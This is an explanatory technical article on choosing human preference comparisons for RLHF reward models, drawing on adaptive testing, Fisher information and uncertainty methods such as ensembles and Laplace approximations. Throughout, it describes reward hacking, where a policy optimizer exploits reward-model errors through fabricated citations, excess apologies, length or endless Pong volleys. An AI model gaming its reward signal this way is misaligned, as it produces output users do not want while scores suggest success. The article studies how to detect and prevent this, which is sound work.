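# Choosing Human Preference Comparisons Where a Policy Optimizer Exploits the Reward Model

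## How comparisons train a reward model and how optimization exploits its errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one in each. A separate model learns from those choices to score outputs, and further training pushes the system toward outputs that score well. Developers of language models use RLHF to make their models more helpful and less harmful. It also works outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used 900 such choices, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips without a hand-written scoring rule.

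In a comparison, or query, a person sees two responses (or two short clips of behavior) and says which is better. That answer is the label. The reward model learns from these labels to score how much people would like a response. The policy is the system being trained, treated as a rule that produces responses or actions. The optimizer is the procedure that changes the policy, or picks among its outputs, to raise the reward model's score.

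### From choices to scores

Nobody gives the reward model numerical grades to copy. Training has to infer scores from choices, and that takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

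P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is 2 points above B's, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88, so people should pick A 88% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Because only gaps matter, adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predictions, and comparisons can't determine the zero point of the scale.

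Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. If the model scores response A 2 points above response B, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. A choice that contradicts a confident prediction therefore changes the model most.

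Some of those contradictions are label noise, the variation in people's answers that would remain even if we knew the true rewards. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues included noise in the formula by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better.

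### From scores to a policy

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty and maximize

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

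where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those it began with, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the term partly to keep the policy from producing summaries too unlike those the reward model had learned from.

### How a rare error becomes a large loss

They had reason to worry, because a reward model can be right almost everywhere and still be a bad thing to maximize. Take an invented case. A policy's ordinary responses have true rewards scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. One response in a hundred has a quirk, say a string of confident but made-up citations. Its true reward is −1, and the reward model scores it at 4. The average error over all responses is 0.05 points. Accuracy on randomly drawn pairs hardly suffers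 either, because only 2% of pairs contain a quirky response. Best-of-n sampling, however, picks out exactly those responses:

| Responses drawn (n) | Average score of the pick | Average true reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 4.0 | −0.9 |

Ten draws rarely include the quirk, so selection usually works as intended. With 500 draws, a quirky response is present 99% of the time and nearly always gets the highest score. The score is then at its highest, but the true reward is lower than with no selection. Regret is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Selecting by true reward from the same 500 draws would have given a response worth about 3, so the regret is about 3.9 points, compared with about 0.2 for 10 draws.

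Real reward models tend to have more mundane quirks. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to overrate apologies. The policy kept producing them until training collapsed. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) regard surface features such as length, politeness and formatting as the most common target of exploitation.

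Reinforcement learning can produce worse results than those in the table. The quirky responses in the table stayed at 1% of the supply, whereas a policy in training produces more and more of whatever scores well, including kinds of response that no labeler compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, treats this as a form of covariate shift, in which a model is used on inputs distributed differently from those it learned on. Harder optimization may make the policy's responses less similar to the labeled ones.

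### The rise and fall of true reward

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asking labelers to compare the output with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

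Tracing the full curve with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a model in the human's place. A reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true, or "gold", reward. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, always in favor of the response with the higher gold reward. The researchers set a tenth of these aside for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against the small models and tracked the gold reward. It rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the curves:

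Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the gain from optimizing and β the loss from overoptimization. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where the true reward is α²/4β, so halving β doubles the highest true reward that best-of-n can reach. The researchers chose this formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it on a run with n up to 60,000.

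Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy and acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this finding depends on training settings. They attribute β mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labeled comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

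The gold reward model stands in for human judgment and shares its architecture with the models that learned from it, so the exact curves may not hold for people. The general shape seems more robust. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and overoptimization evidently still occurs. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit the win rates of these methods, though a simple quadratic in d fit them about equally well.

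In their statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that the error that matters is the reward model's error on the response that optimization selects. This error can be large even when average accuracy on labeled comparisons is high, so a good result on held-out comparisons does not establish that a reward model is safe to optimize. The remedies they discuss include averaging several reward models and subtracting a penalty wherever the score is uncertain. They consider how estimation error grows under optimization to be one of the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

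### Labels collected in advance

Penalties keep the policy away from responses whose predicted reward is doubtful. People can also label those responses, and early experiments on games suggest that this is necessary.

Christiano and colleagues normally gathered comparisons throughout training, using clips of the policy's current behavior. In one test they gathered all the comparisons at the start, and the results were poor. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and training had maximized that part. A program supplied the labels in this test from the game's real score, so human carelessness cannot explain the failure.

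Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a more direct test on nine games. They took the reward model from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained while the reward model was still being updated. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where predicted reward climbed while the game score fell sharply. The curves showing this collapse come from one run per game. When labeling continued during training, they found no persistent exploitation, because a loophole appeared in the clips once the policy used it often enough, and the next labels counted against it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, later found related failures on other tasks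 when they reused learned rewards to train new policies.

Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips at random from the policy's recent behavior. Their result is therefore evidence for labeling on-policy clips, meaning clips the current policy produces, but not for any particular way of ranking the candidates.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much fresh labels should raise the true reward. If training runs in k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, their reinforcement-learning formula gives a final true reward that is βd log k higher than a single round would give. This assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up, and they left testing it to later work. The increase offsets only the loss that β describes, and ordinary random error in the scores still lowers the true reward as much as before.

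### What an answer can teach

Collecting more comparisons without choosing them carefully improves true reward slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Even when best-of-n sampling was stopped where true reward peaked, that reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold range. The pattern held when simulated noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fit about as well, which is still slow growth. The theory behind the law assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, so the law doesn't show how much a better choice of comparisons could achieve. Aouad and colleagues name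 adaptive collection as future work.

Choosing comparisons well requires estimating what the labels so far leave uncertain. The posterior is the probability assigned to each possible reward function given those labels. Suppose that two reward functions remain, equally probable. A is 4 points better than B under one and 4 points worse under the other. The predicted answer is 50–50, but a single answer in favor of A moves the probabilities of the two reward functions to 98–2. This uncertainty is called epistemic because more labels could remove it. Now suppose instead that the posterior puts all its probability on A and B being equally good. The predicted answer is again 50–50, but a thousand more answers comparing them would not change the posterior, because the only remaining uncertainty is label noise.

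Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. For an answer with probability p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.53 bits at 88% and zero when the answer is certain. Both pairs above have an entropy of 1 bit, but only one is worth labeling. A developer who sent labelers the least predictable comparisons could spend much of the budget on ties.

Uncertainty that more labels could remove is not always worth removing. In the invented example with the quirky citations, another thousand labels on ordinary responses would not improve the pick from 500 draws, but a few labels on the quirk could eliminate most of the regret. Nobody knows in advance what the quirk is, and a policy can produce far more pairs of responses than people can read, so the problem is to choose which comparisons to show people when the number of labels is limited.

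## What adaptive testing teaches about choosing the next question

Examiners face a similar problem because they have more questions than anyone could answer and want to estimate a person's ability from a few of them. In computerized adaptive testing, a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. Large admissions tests such as the GRE and GMAT became adaptive in the 1990s, but *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. It also notes that adaptive testing resembles active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. The question bank corresponds to the unlabeled examples, and the examinee to the annotator.

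### How an adaptive test runs

The work starts before anyone sits the test. Testers give each question, or item, to many people and estimate its properties from their answers. This is calibration, and it produces a calibrated item bank. In the simplest model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, an item's only property is its difficulty b. An examinee of ability θ answers it correctly with probability

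P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, in logits. An examinee whose ability is 1 logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly.

In an adaptive test, the computer makes a provisional estimate of the examinee's ability, picks the item that should be most informative at that estimate, and updates the estimate after the answer. It repeats this until the estimate is precise enough or the examinee has answered a set number of questions.

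Chang and Ying (2009) describe a version for the Rasch model in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*. As long as every answer is right, the most likely ability is infinite, so the procedure first raises the difficulty until the examinee makes a mistake. If the first answer is wrong, it lowers the difficulty until one is right. Suppose an examinee gets items of difficulty 0 and 1 right and misses one of difficulty 2. The ability that makes these answers most probable is 1.8, so the next item should have that difficulty. A right answer then raises the estimate to 2.5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1.2.

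Why match difficulty to ability? The reason is Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer is expected to sharpen an estimate near its current value. It is easiest to see in the two-parameter model, which gives each item a discrimination a as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Information = a² P(1 − P)

Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In the Rasch model it is 1 for every item, so information peaks at 0.25, when the examinee has an even chance. An item the examinee has a 90% chance of getting right gives only 0.09. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 logits therefore takes 45 well-matched items or 124 of the easy ones. Chang and Ying proved that when items of every difficulty are available, the procedure's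 estimate becomes as precise, in the long run, as if every item had been matched to the examinee's true ability from the start.

Discrimination complicates the choice, because a steep item is informative only over a narrow range:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 logit | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 logits | 0.10 | 0.02 |

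At a distance of 2 logits, the sharper item is the worse one. A rule that maximizes information at the current estimate will pick sharp items from the beginning, when the estimate may easily be 2 logits off. Chang and Ying constructed an extreme case in which discrimination rises with the cube of the question number. An estimate that starts too low can then stay too low forever, even if every later answer is right, because each answer moves it less than the last. One remedy is to use the less discriminating items first. Zhuang and colleagues describe another, which is to average an item's ability to separate examinees over a range around the estimate that starts wide and narrows as answers come in.

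### The same formula for comparisons

The Rasch formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula when r(A) − r(B) replaces θ − b, so response A takes the place of the examinee and response B sets the difficulty. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) suggest in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* that this similarity helped make the Bradley-Terry model popular with education researchers.

Suppose that the reward is linear, r(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of measured features of a response, such as its length and number of citations, and w holds their unknown weights. Only the difference in features between the two responses, Δφ, affects the answer. Let y be 1 if the labeler picks A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted chance of picking A. The derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weights is (y − p)Δφ. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose and averaging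 over the two possible answers gives the Fisher information of one comparison:

p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

This is the two-parameter formula with the difference in features in place of discrimination. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation*, use a single framework to choose both test items and pairs to rank.

Under this formula, a lopsided comparison can be more informative than a near tie. Suppose every weight is known except the one on citations, which is currently estimated at 1. In one comparison, A has one more citation than B, but B makes up for it on other features, so each is predicted to be equally likely to win. The information about the citation weight is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. In another, A has two more citations and a slight edge elsewhere, so its predicted chance of winning is 90%. The information is 0.09 × 2² = 0.36, even though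 the answer is more predictable, with an entropy of 0.47 bits against 1 bit. If citations were the only feature, two responses could tie only by having the same number of citations, and the answer would give no information about the citation weight. The most informative comparison would then be one where the predicted probability is about 92%.

Label noise or a wrong prediction can remove this advantage. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information from the two comparisons is 0.20 and 0.22, practically a tie. If people would really pick A 99% of the time in the second comparison, its information is only 0.04. Comparisons with large feature differences, like very discriminating test items, are informative only if the current estimate is about right.

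### Aiming at the pass mark

Many tests exist only to decide whether someone passes. Thompson (2007), in *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*, lists five components of such a test: a psychometric model, a calibrated item bank, a starting point, a selection algorithm and a termination criterion. The first three can be the same as in an ordinary adaptive test, but the selection algorithm often differs. Haring (2014) explains in *A Comparison of Three Statistical Testing Procedures for Computerized Classification Testing* that an ordinary adaptive test picks items that are informative at the examinee's estimated ability, whereas tests built on the sequential probability ratio test pick items that are informative around the pass mark, or cut score. This procedure compares how probable the answers are for someone just above the mark and someone just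 below it, and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities is high or low enough.

Adaptive tests save questions by measuring each candidate only as precisely as the pass-or-fail decision requires. Linacre (2006), in *Computer-Adaptive Tests (CAT), Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, calculated how many items matched to the candidate's ability are needed to make that decision with 95% confidence. If the estimate is 1 logit from the pass mark, 16 items are enough. At half a logit it takes 62, and at a tenth of a logit 1,537. A strong candidate can therefore pass early with a very rough score, and most of the questions go to borderline candidates.

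An item between the pass mark and the examinee's ability can be more efficient than an item at the mark. An examinee 2 logits above the mark has an 88% chance of success on an item at the mark, while someone exactly at the mark has a 50% chance, a gap of 38 points. An item at the examinee's own level gives the same gap (50% against 12%), but an item halfway between gives a gap of 46 points (73% against 27%). Using items at the mark has a practical advantage because testers know the mark from the first question, while early ability estimates are poor. For borderline examinees, who need the most questions, all three choices are about equally efficient.

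This is the closest precedent in testing for aiming questions at a decision. In the invented example with the quirky citations, any evidence that the quirky response's true reward was clearly below 3, roughly the value of the best ordinary response among 500, would have changed the pick, even without showing that it was −1.

Evaluators of language models have begun to use the same idea. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) ranks a few models and stops testing once every neighboring pair in the ranking is in order with 95% confidence or the budget runs out. On five benchmarks this took 2% of the items, and the rankings agreed better with the full results than rankings from random items with the same budget did (a rank correlation of 0.75, 0.13 higher). Stopping this way used 32% fewer items than adaptive tests of fixed length. The 2% excludes the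 work of calibrating the items, which the savings offset only after about 70 models have taken the test.

### Troubles with adaptive selection

A rule that always picks the item with the highest selection score uses a handful of items over and over, which wastes the rest of the bank and makes it easier for examinees to pass on the questions. Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe the usual ways to limit this repetition, called exposure control, in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*. The Sympson-Hetter method tracks how often each item appears and steers the rates toward a target. Another method picks at random from the few most informative items. Their own system, for the practice version of the Duolingo English Test, adds random noise to each item's discrimination before ranking the items. Secrecy matters little for preference comparisons, but a rule that keeps choosing the same kind of pair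 would use the labels on a small part of what the policy can produce.

Selection also favors items whose quality the testers have overestimated. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe adaptive testing as choosing the best subset from many variables, which tends to capitalize on estimation error. If 100 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and their calibration errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 20 highest estimates will average about 1.28. Because information depends on the square of discrimination, a test made of those 20 items will seem to give nearly two-thirds more information than it does.

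Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations with banks of 197 and 788 items, calibrated on 500 to 2,000 simulated people. Over wide ranges of ability, adaptive tests overstated their precision by up to 40%, although the actual errors in the ability estimates showed no such distortion. The overstatement grew with the size of the bank relative to the length of the test. An earlier study by van der Linden and Glas, summarized in the same paper, found that the selection rule favored the items with the least calibration data, and that exposure control only partly helped. In some conditions, a larger bank made the ability estimates worse.

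Someone who searches a million candidate pairs for the most informative one will tend to find a pair whose informativeness is overestimated. Best-of-n sampling picks overscored responses for the same reason. A standard precaution in adaptive testing is to calibrate the items twice on separate data, using one set of estimates to select items and the other to score the test.

Comparative judgement provides a warning that is closer to home, because it uses the same data and the same model as reward learning. Judges compare pairs of essays, and the Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores. In the adaptive version, an algorithm pairs essays of similar estimated quality. Users reported very high reliability from few comparisons. The standard measure, which Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, set out, is

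reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

where SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and MSE is their average squared standard error. Anything that spreads the scores without raising the standard errors as much will increase it. With an MSE of 0.5, scores with a standard deviation of 1 have a reliability of 0.5, and stretching them to a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 0.88.

Adaptive pairing exaggerates the differences between essays' estimated scores. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated judges who answered at random and still got reliabilities above 0.8. This can happen when an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. With random pairing, it next meets average essays, wins half the time, and drifts back toward the middle. With adaptive pairing, it meets other lucky winners and still wins half the time, but because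 those opponents have high estimated scores, its own estimate stays high.

Hamilton and Tawn show that the distortion affects the scores themselves. They simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, pairing items either at random or, as in a Swiss chess tournament, with others that had won about as often. The field's usual correction for bias worked well with random pairs and poorly with adaptive ones. A different correction did much better, and a method based on resampling removed most of the bias. Wariness of adaptive pairing had meanwhile led one large platform to make its scheme less adaptive and another to stop investigating its own. Kinnear and colleagues report that many researchers now avoid adaptive pairing. Hamilton and Tawn regard this as a loss, because they still consider adaptive pairs more informative per judgement. For reward models, both positions allow the conclusion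 that a figure computed from adaptively chosen comparisons is poor evidence that the selection method worked.

### Where the analogy stops

An ordinary test estimates one number, but a reward has many dimensions. The matrix ΔφΔφᵀ describes a single direction in the space of weights, so one comparison can reveal a lot about the sum of two weights and nothing about their difference. Someone choosing comparisons has to combine the matrices and decide what to minimize. Common choices are the average variance of the weights, the volume of the region in which they probably lie, and the variance in the worst direction. Li and Zhao give an example with two skills and three questions. Repeating any one question never determines both skills, and the best mix of questions depends on the skills the test is meant to measure. They proved that a greedy rule that looks only one question ahead still finds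 the best mix in the long run. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of possible questions and a correct model, and someone training a large neural reward model on a few thousand labels has neither. The discussion of information gain below covers how to use Fisher information on such models.

Reward models also lack a calibrated item bank. Sharpnack and colleagues say that calibration usually takes hundreds of responses per item, which testers can justify because thousands of examinees will see the item afterward. A preference comparison is usually put to a labeler only once. Its difficulty is the gap between two rewards, which is what the labels are meant to estimate.

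One way around this is to predict the properties of items from their text. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) does this for rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as required content or errors to avoid. A judge model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion for each response, and the verdicts together determine the reward. The paper treats criteria as test items and response quality as ability. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion. The selection rule then sums each unjudged criterion's Fisher information over the eight responses to a prompt, sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge, and re-estimates the quality of the responses before choosing again.

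This rule could skip 21% of the criteria and still reproduce the training signal from a full rubric with a correlation of 0.95, while random selection could skip 10%. Yazdani and colleagues then trained policies with half of the criteria. Average scores stayed within 0.1 points of a standard method that judged every criterion, and the number of judge requests fell by 49% on the medical and science datasets. Much of this performance came from the new way of scoring, which beat the standard method by 1.2 points when both used the full rubric. Under the new scoring, choosing half the criteria at random lowered scores by 1.6 points, and choosing them by Fisher information lowered scores by about 1.2. With one training run per condition, a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence for the selection rule. The method also reduced calls to a judge model, not human labels, and since the final scores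 count satisfied rubric criteria too, they can't show whether the rubrics reward the right things.

The largest difference is that a policy optimizer exploits the reward model's errors, whereas examinees, even those who cheat, don't search the item bank for questions whose difficulty the testers misjudged. If an ability estimate is off by 0.3 logits, the score is off by the same amount and there is little other effect. Optimization can make a rare error in the reward model common, because the policy learns to produce the responses that the model overrates.

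Choosing comparisons by Fisher information may even skip the ones that would expose such a mistake, because Fisher information depends on the reward model's own predictions. In the invented example, the reward model scores a quirky response at 4 and a typical one at 0, so it predicts that people will prefer the quirky response 98% of the time. That makes p(1 − p) just 0.018, and the comparison ranks low. At the true rewards of −1 and 0, people would prefer the quirky response 27% of the time, and p(1 − p) would be 0.20, eleven times as high.

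## Estimating what the reward model does not know

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, although many other sets of scores might fit the same labels. The Fisher information of a comparison is computed from that one set of scores, which is why the comparison with the quirky citations ranked so low. A better selection rule needs the posterior over reward functions, or at least samples from it. Nobody can compute an exact posterior over the millions or billions of weights in a neural network, so every practical method approximates it.

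### Why the difference matters

Suppose that four reward functions remain, all equally probable. Responses A and B answer one prompt, and C and D answer another.

| Reward function | A | B | A − B | C | D | C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rewards of A and B each range over 6 points, but A is 1 point better under every function. People will pick A 73% of the time whichever function is right, so their answer teaches nothing. The rewards of C and D range over only 1 point, but the functions disagree about which is better. A single answer in favor of C raises the probability of functions 2 and 4 together from 50% to 73%. In general,

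Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Var(r(A)) + Var(r(B)) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

and a rule that looks at each response's own variance omits the last term. It would send A and B to the labelers.

This happens with real reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward scale, so separately trained models can add different constants to all the rewards for a prompt. The constant doesn't change which response to that prompt scores highest. They removed most of this freedom with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair toward zero.

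*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, uses a similar penalty in its ensembles, but it puts an interval around each reward separately and then subtracts the bottom of one interval from the top of the other. With intervals of one standard deviation, the probability that people prefer A to B could be anything from 2% to almost 100%, even though all four reward functions put it at 73%. It is safer to calculate the difference under each reward function first and then measure how much the differences vary.

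### Ensembles

The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights of the layer that produces the score and the order of the training examples. For each comparison, every model gives a difference between the two responses' scores, and the standard deviation of these differences serves as the uncertainty. An ensemble typically has five members, which takes five times the computation for training and scoring. To reduce this, members can share one language model and differ only in a small network on top, called a head. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of such heads.

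Heads that learn from the same labels may end up too similar. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a remedy for reinforcement learning in 2018, which is to give each member a fixed random prior network:

r_k(x) = f_k(x) + s · p_k(x)

Here p_k is a network with fixed random weights, s sets its scale, and f_k is the part that learns. On responses similar to the labeled ones, f_k has to compensate for p_k because the sum must fit the labels. On unfamiliar responses it doesn't have to, so the members' scores still differ. Suppose that no labeled response contains a citation. Ordinary members that start with almost no weight on citations will all continue to give them almost no value, whereas members with random priors will give them different values. The method adds one small untrained network per member, and the developer has to choose s. *RewardUQ* includes a milder version that penalizes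 each head for moving away from its own random starting weights.

Ensemble uncertainty estimates have performed unevenly in tests. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found only a weak correlation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its error, even on synthetic data where they knew the label noise exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared ensembles with several alternatives, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to vary its scores. Most of the methods identified reliable predictions better than using no uncertainty estimate, but their results were inconsistent across three preference datasets. In the tests for *RewardUQ*, the model's size and prior training mattered most, and most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modeling.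 A developer should probably choose the starting model before comparing uncertainty methods.

### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained reward model. Near the best-fitting weights, the training loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. The shallower the bowl is in a given direction, the further the weights can move that way and still fit the labels. The approximation treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centered at the bottom of the bowl, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

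For a whole language model this matrix would be far too large to store, so developers usually apply the method only to the last layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, w · φ(x). Then

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Var(r(A) − r(B)) = Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ

The sum adds the Fisher information of each labeled comparison, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights toward zero. Suppose λ is 1 and people have labeled ten comparisons. In each, the two responses differ only by one unit of length, and the predicted probability is 50%. The entry for length is then 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5, so the standard deviation of its weight is 1/√3.5, or 0.53. The responses in each pair did not differ in citations, so the weight on citations still has a standard deviation of 1.

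According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), scoring a response this way takes one pass through the network plus a multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, computed the exact Hessian for a last layer of about 512 weights. Computing the Hessian requires a pass over all the labels, so it takes longer as labels accumulate.

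They used the resulting uncertainty to choose pairs of responses, then compared a reward model trained on those pairs with one trained on random pairs. Both models were built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. After 1,400 labels, accuracy was 59.7% with the chosen pairs and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, it was 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run.

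The method's figures come from the best of five settings for how much to favor uncertainty over strength when choosing the second response. The 63.5% came from the setting that considered only strength, while choosing only for uncertainty gave 58.7%. Cercola and colleagues trained about 6 million weights, but their approximation covers uncertainty in only the last 512. They used labels from another reward model and left testing on a fully trained policy to future work. The experiment is therefore modest evidence for the selection rule and provides little evidence about whether the uncertainty is accurate where a policy would exploit the reward model.

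### Kalman filtering in a small subspace

A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity, such as the position of an aircraft, by correcting an estimate after each noisy measurement. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply one to a reward model. The hidden quantity is the model's weights, and each answer is a measurement. Their method, Preference EKF (for extended Kalman filter), restricts the weights to

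θ = θ* + Az

where z contains only 200 numbers. The starting point θ* comes from ordinary training on a small set of labels, and A holds the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. The filter keeps a mean and a 200 × 200 covariance matrix Σ for z. With y again 1 if the labeler picks A and 0 otherwise, each answer changes the estimate, in simplified form, as follows:

h = p(1 − p) (∇r(A) − ∇r(B))

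K = Σh / (hᵀΣh + V)

mean ← mean + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − KhᵀΣ

Here ∇r is the derivative of the reward with respect to z, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer. h contains the difference of the two derivatives, so anything that shifts both rewards equally cancels out.

The filter outputs a Gaussian from which a developer can draw as many reward models as needed; Zhou and Biyik drew 100. Because the filter processes each label only once, it ran about five times as fast as a five-member ensemble. Zhou and Biyik tested the filter on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and a robotic hand, with 60 simulated answers per task. It predicted new answers as well as or better than four alternatives, including an ensemble and a Laplace approximation, and had the lowest calibration error. Policies trained on the learned rewards did about equally well whichever method had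 learned the rewards. The main experiments used small networks with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

They hold the noise variance V at 0.07, a simplification that matters for overoptimization. The noise in a Bradley-Terry answer has variance p(1 − p), which shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. For a single weight with variance 1 and a comparison in which the derivatives differ by 1, an answer moves the estimate by 0.94 if the model predicted 50–50. If the model predicts A with 98% confidence and the labeler picks B, the estimate moves by only 0.27. With the Bradley-Terry variance in place of V, the same answer would move it by 0.96. Holding V constant limits the effect of careless answers, but it also slows the correction of confident errors, which are the ones an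 optimizer exploits.

### Errors that all the members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that a score is right. Write each member's error on a response as c + u, where c is the same for all members and u is independent for each. For K members,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

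expected disagreement = (K − 1)/K × Var(u)

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula, and adding members does not reduce it in the first. No other calculation on the scores can recover it, because the scores would all stay the same if the true quality of some responses were 5 points lower and every member's error on them were 5 points higher. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as a human label.

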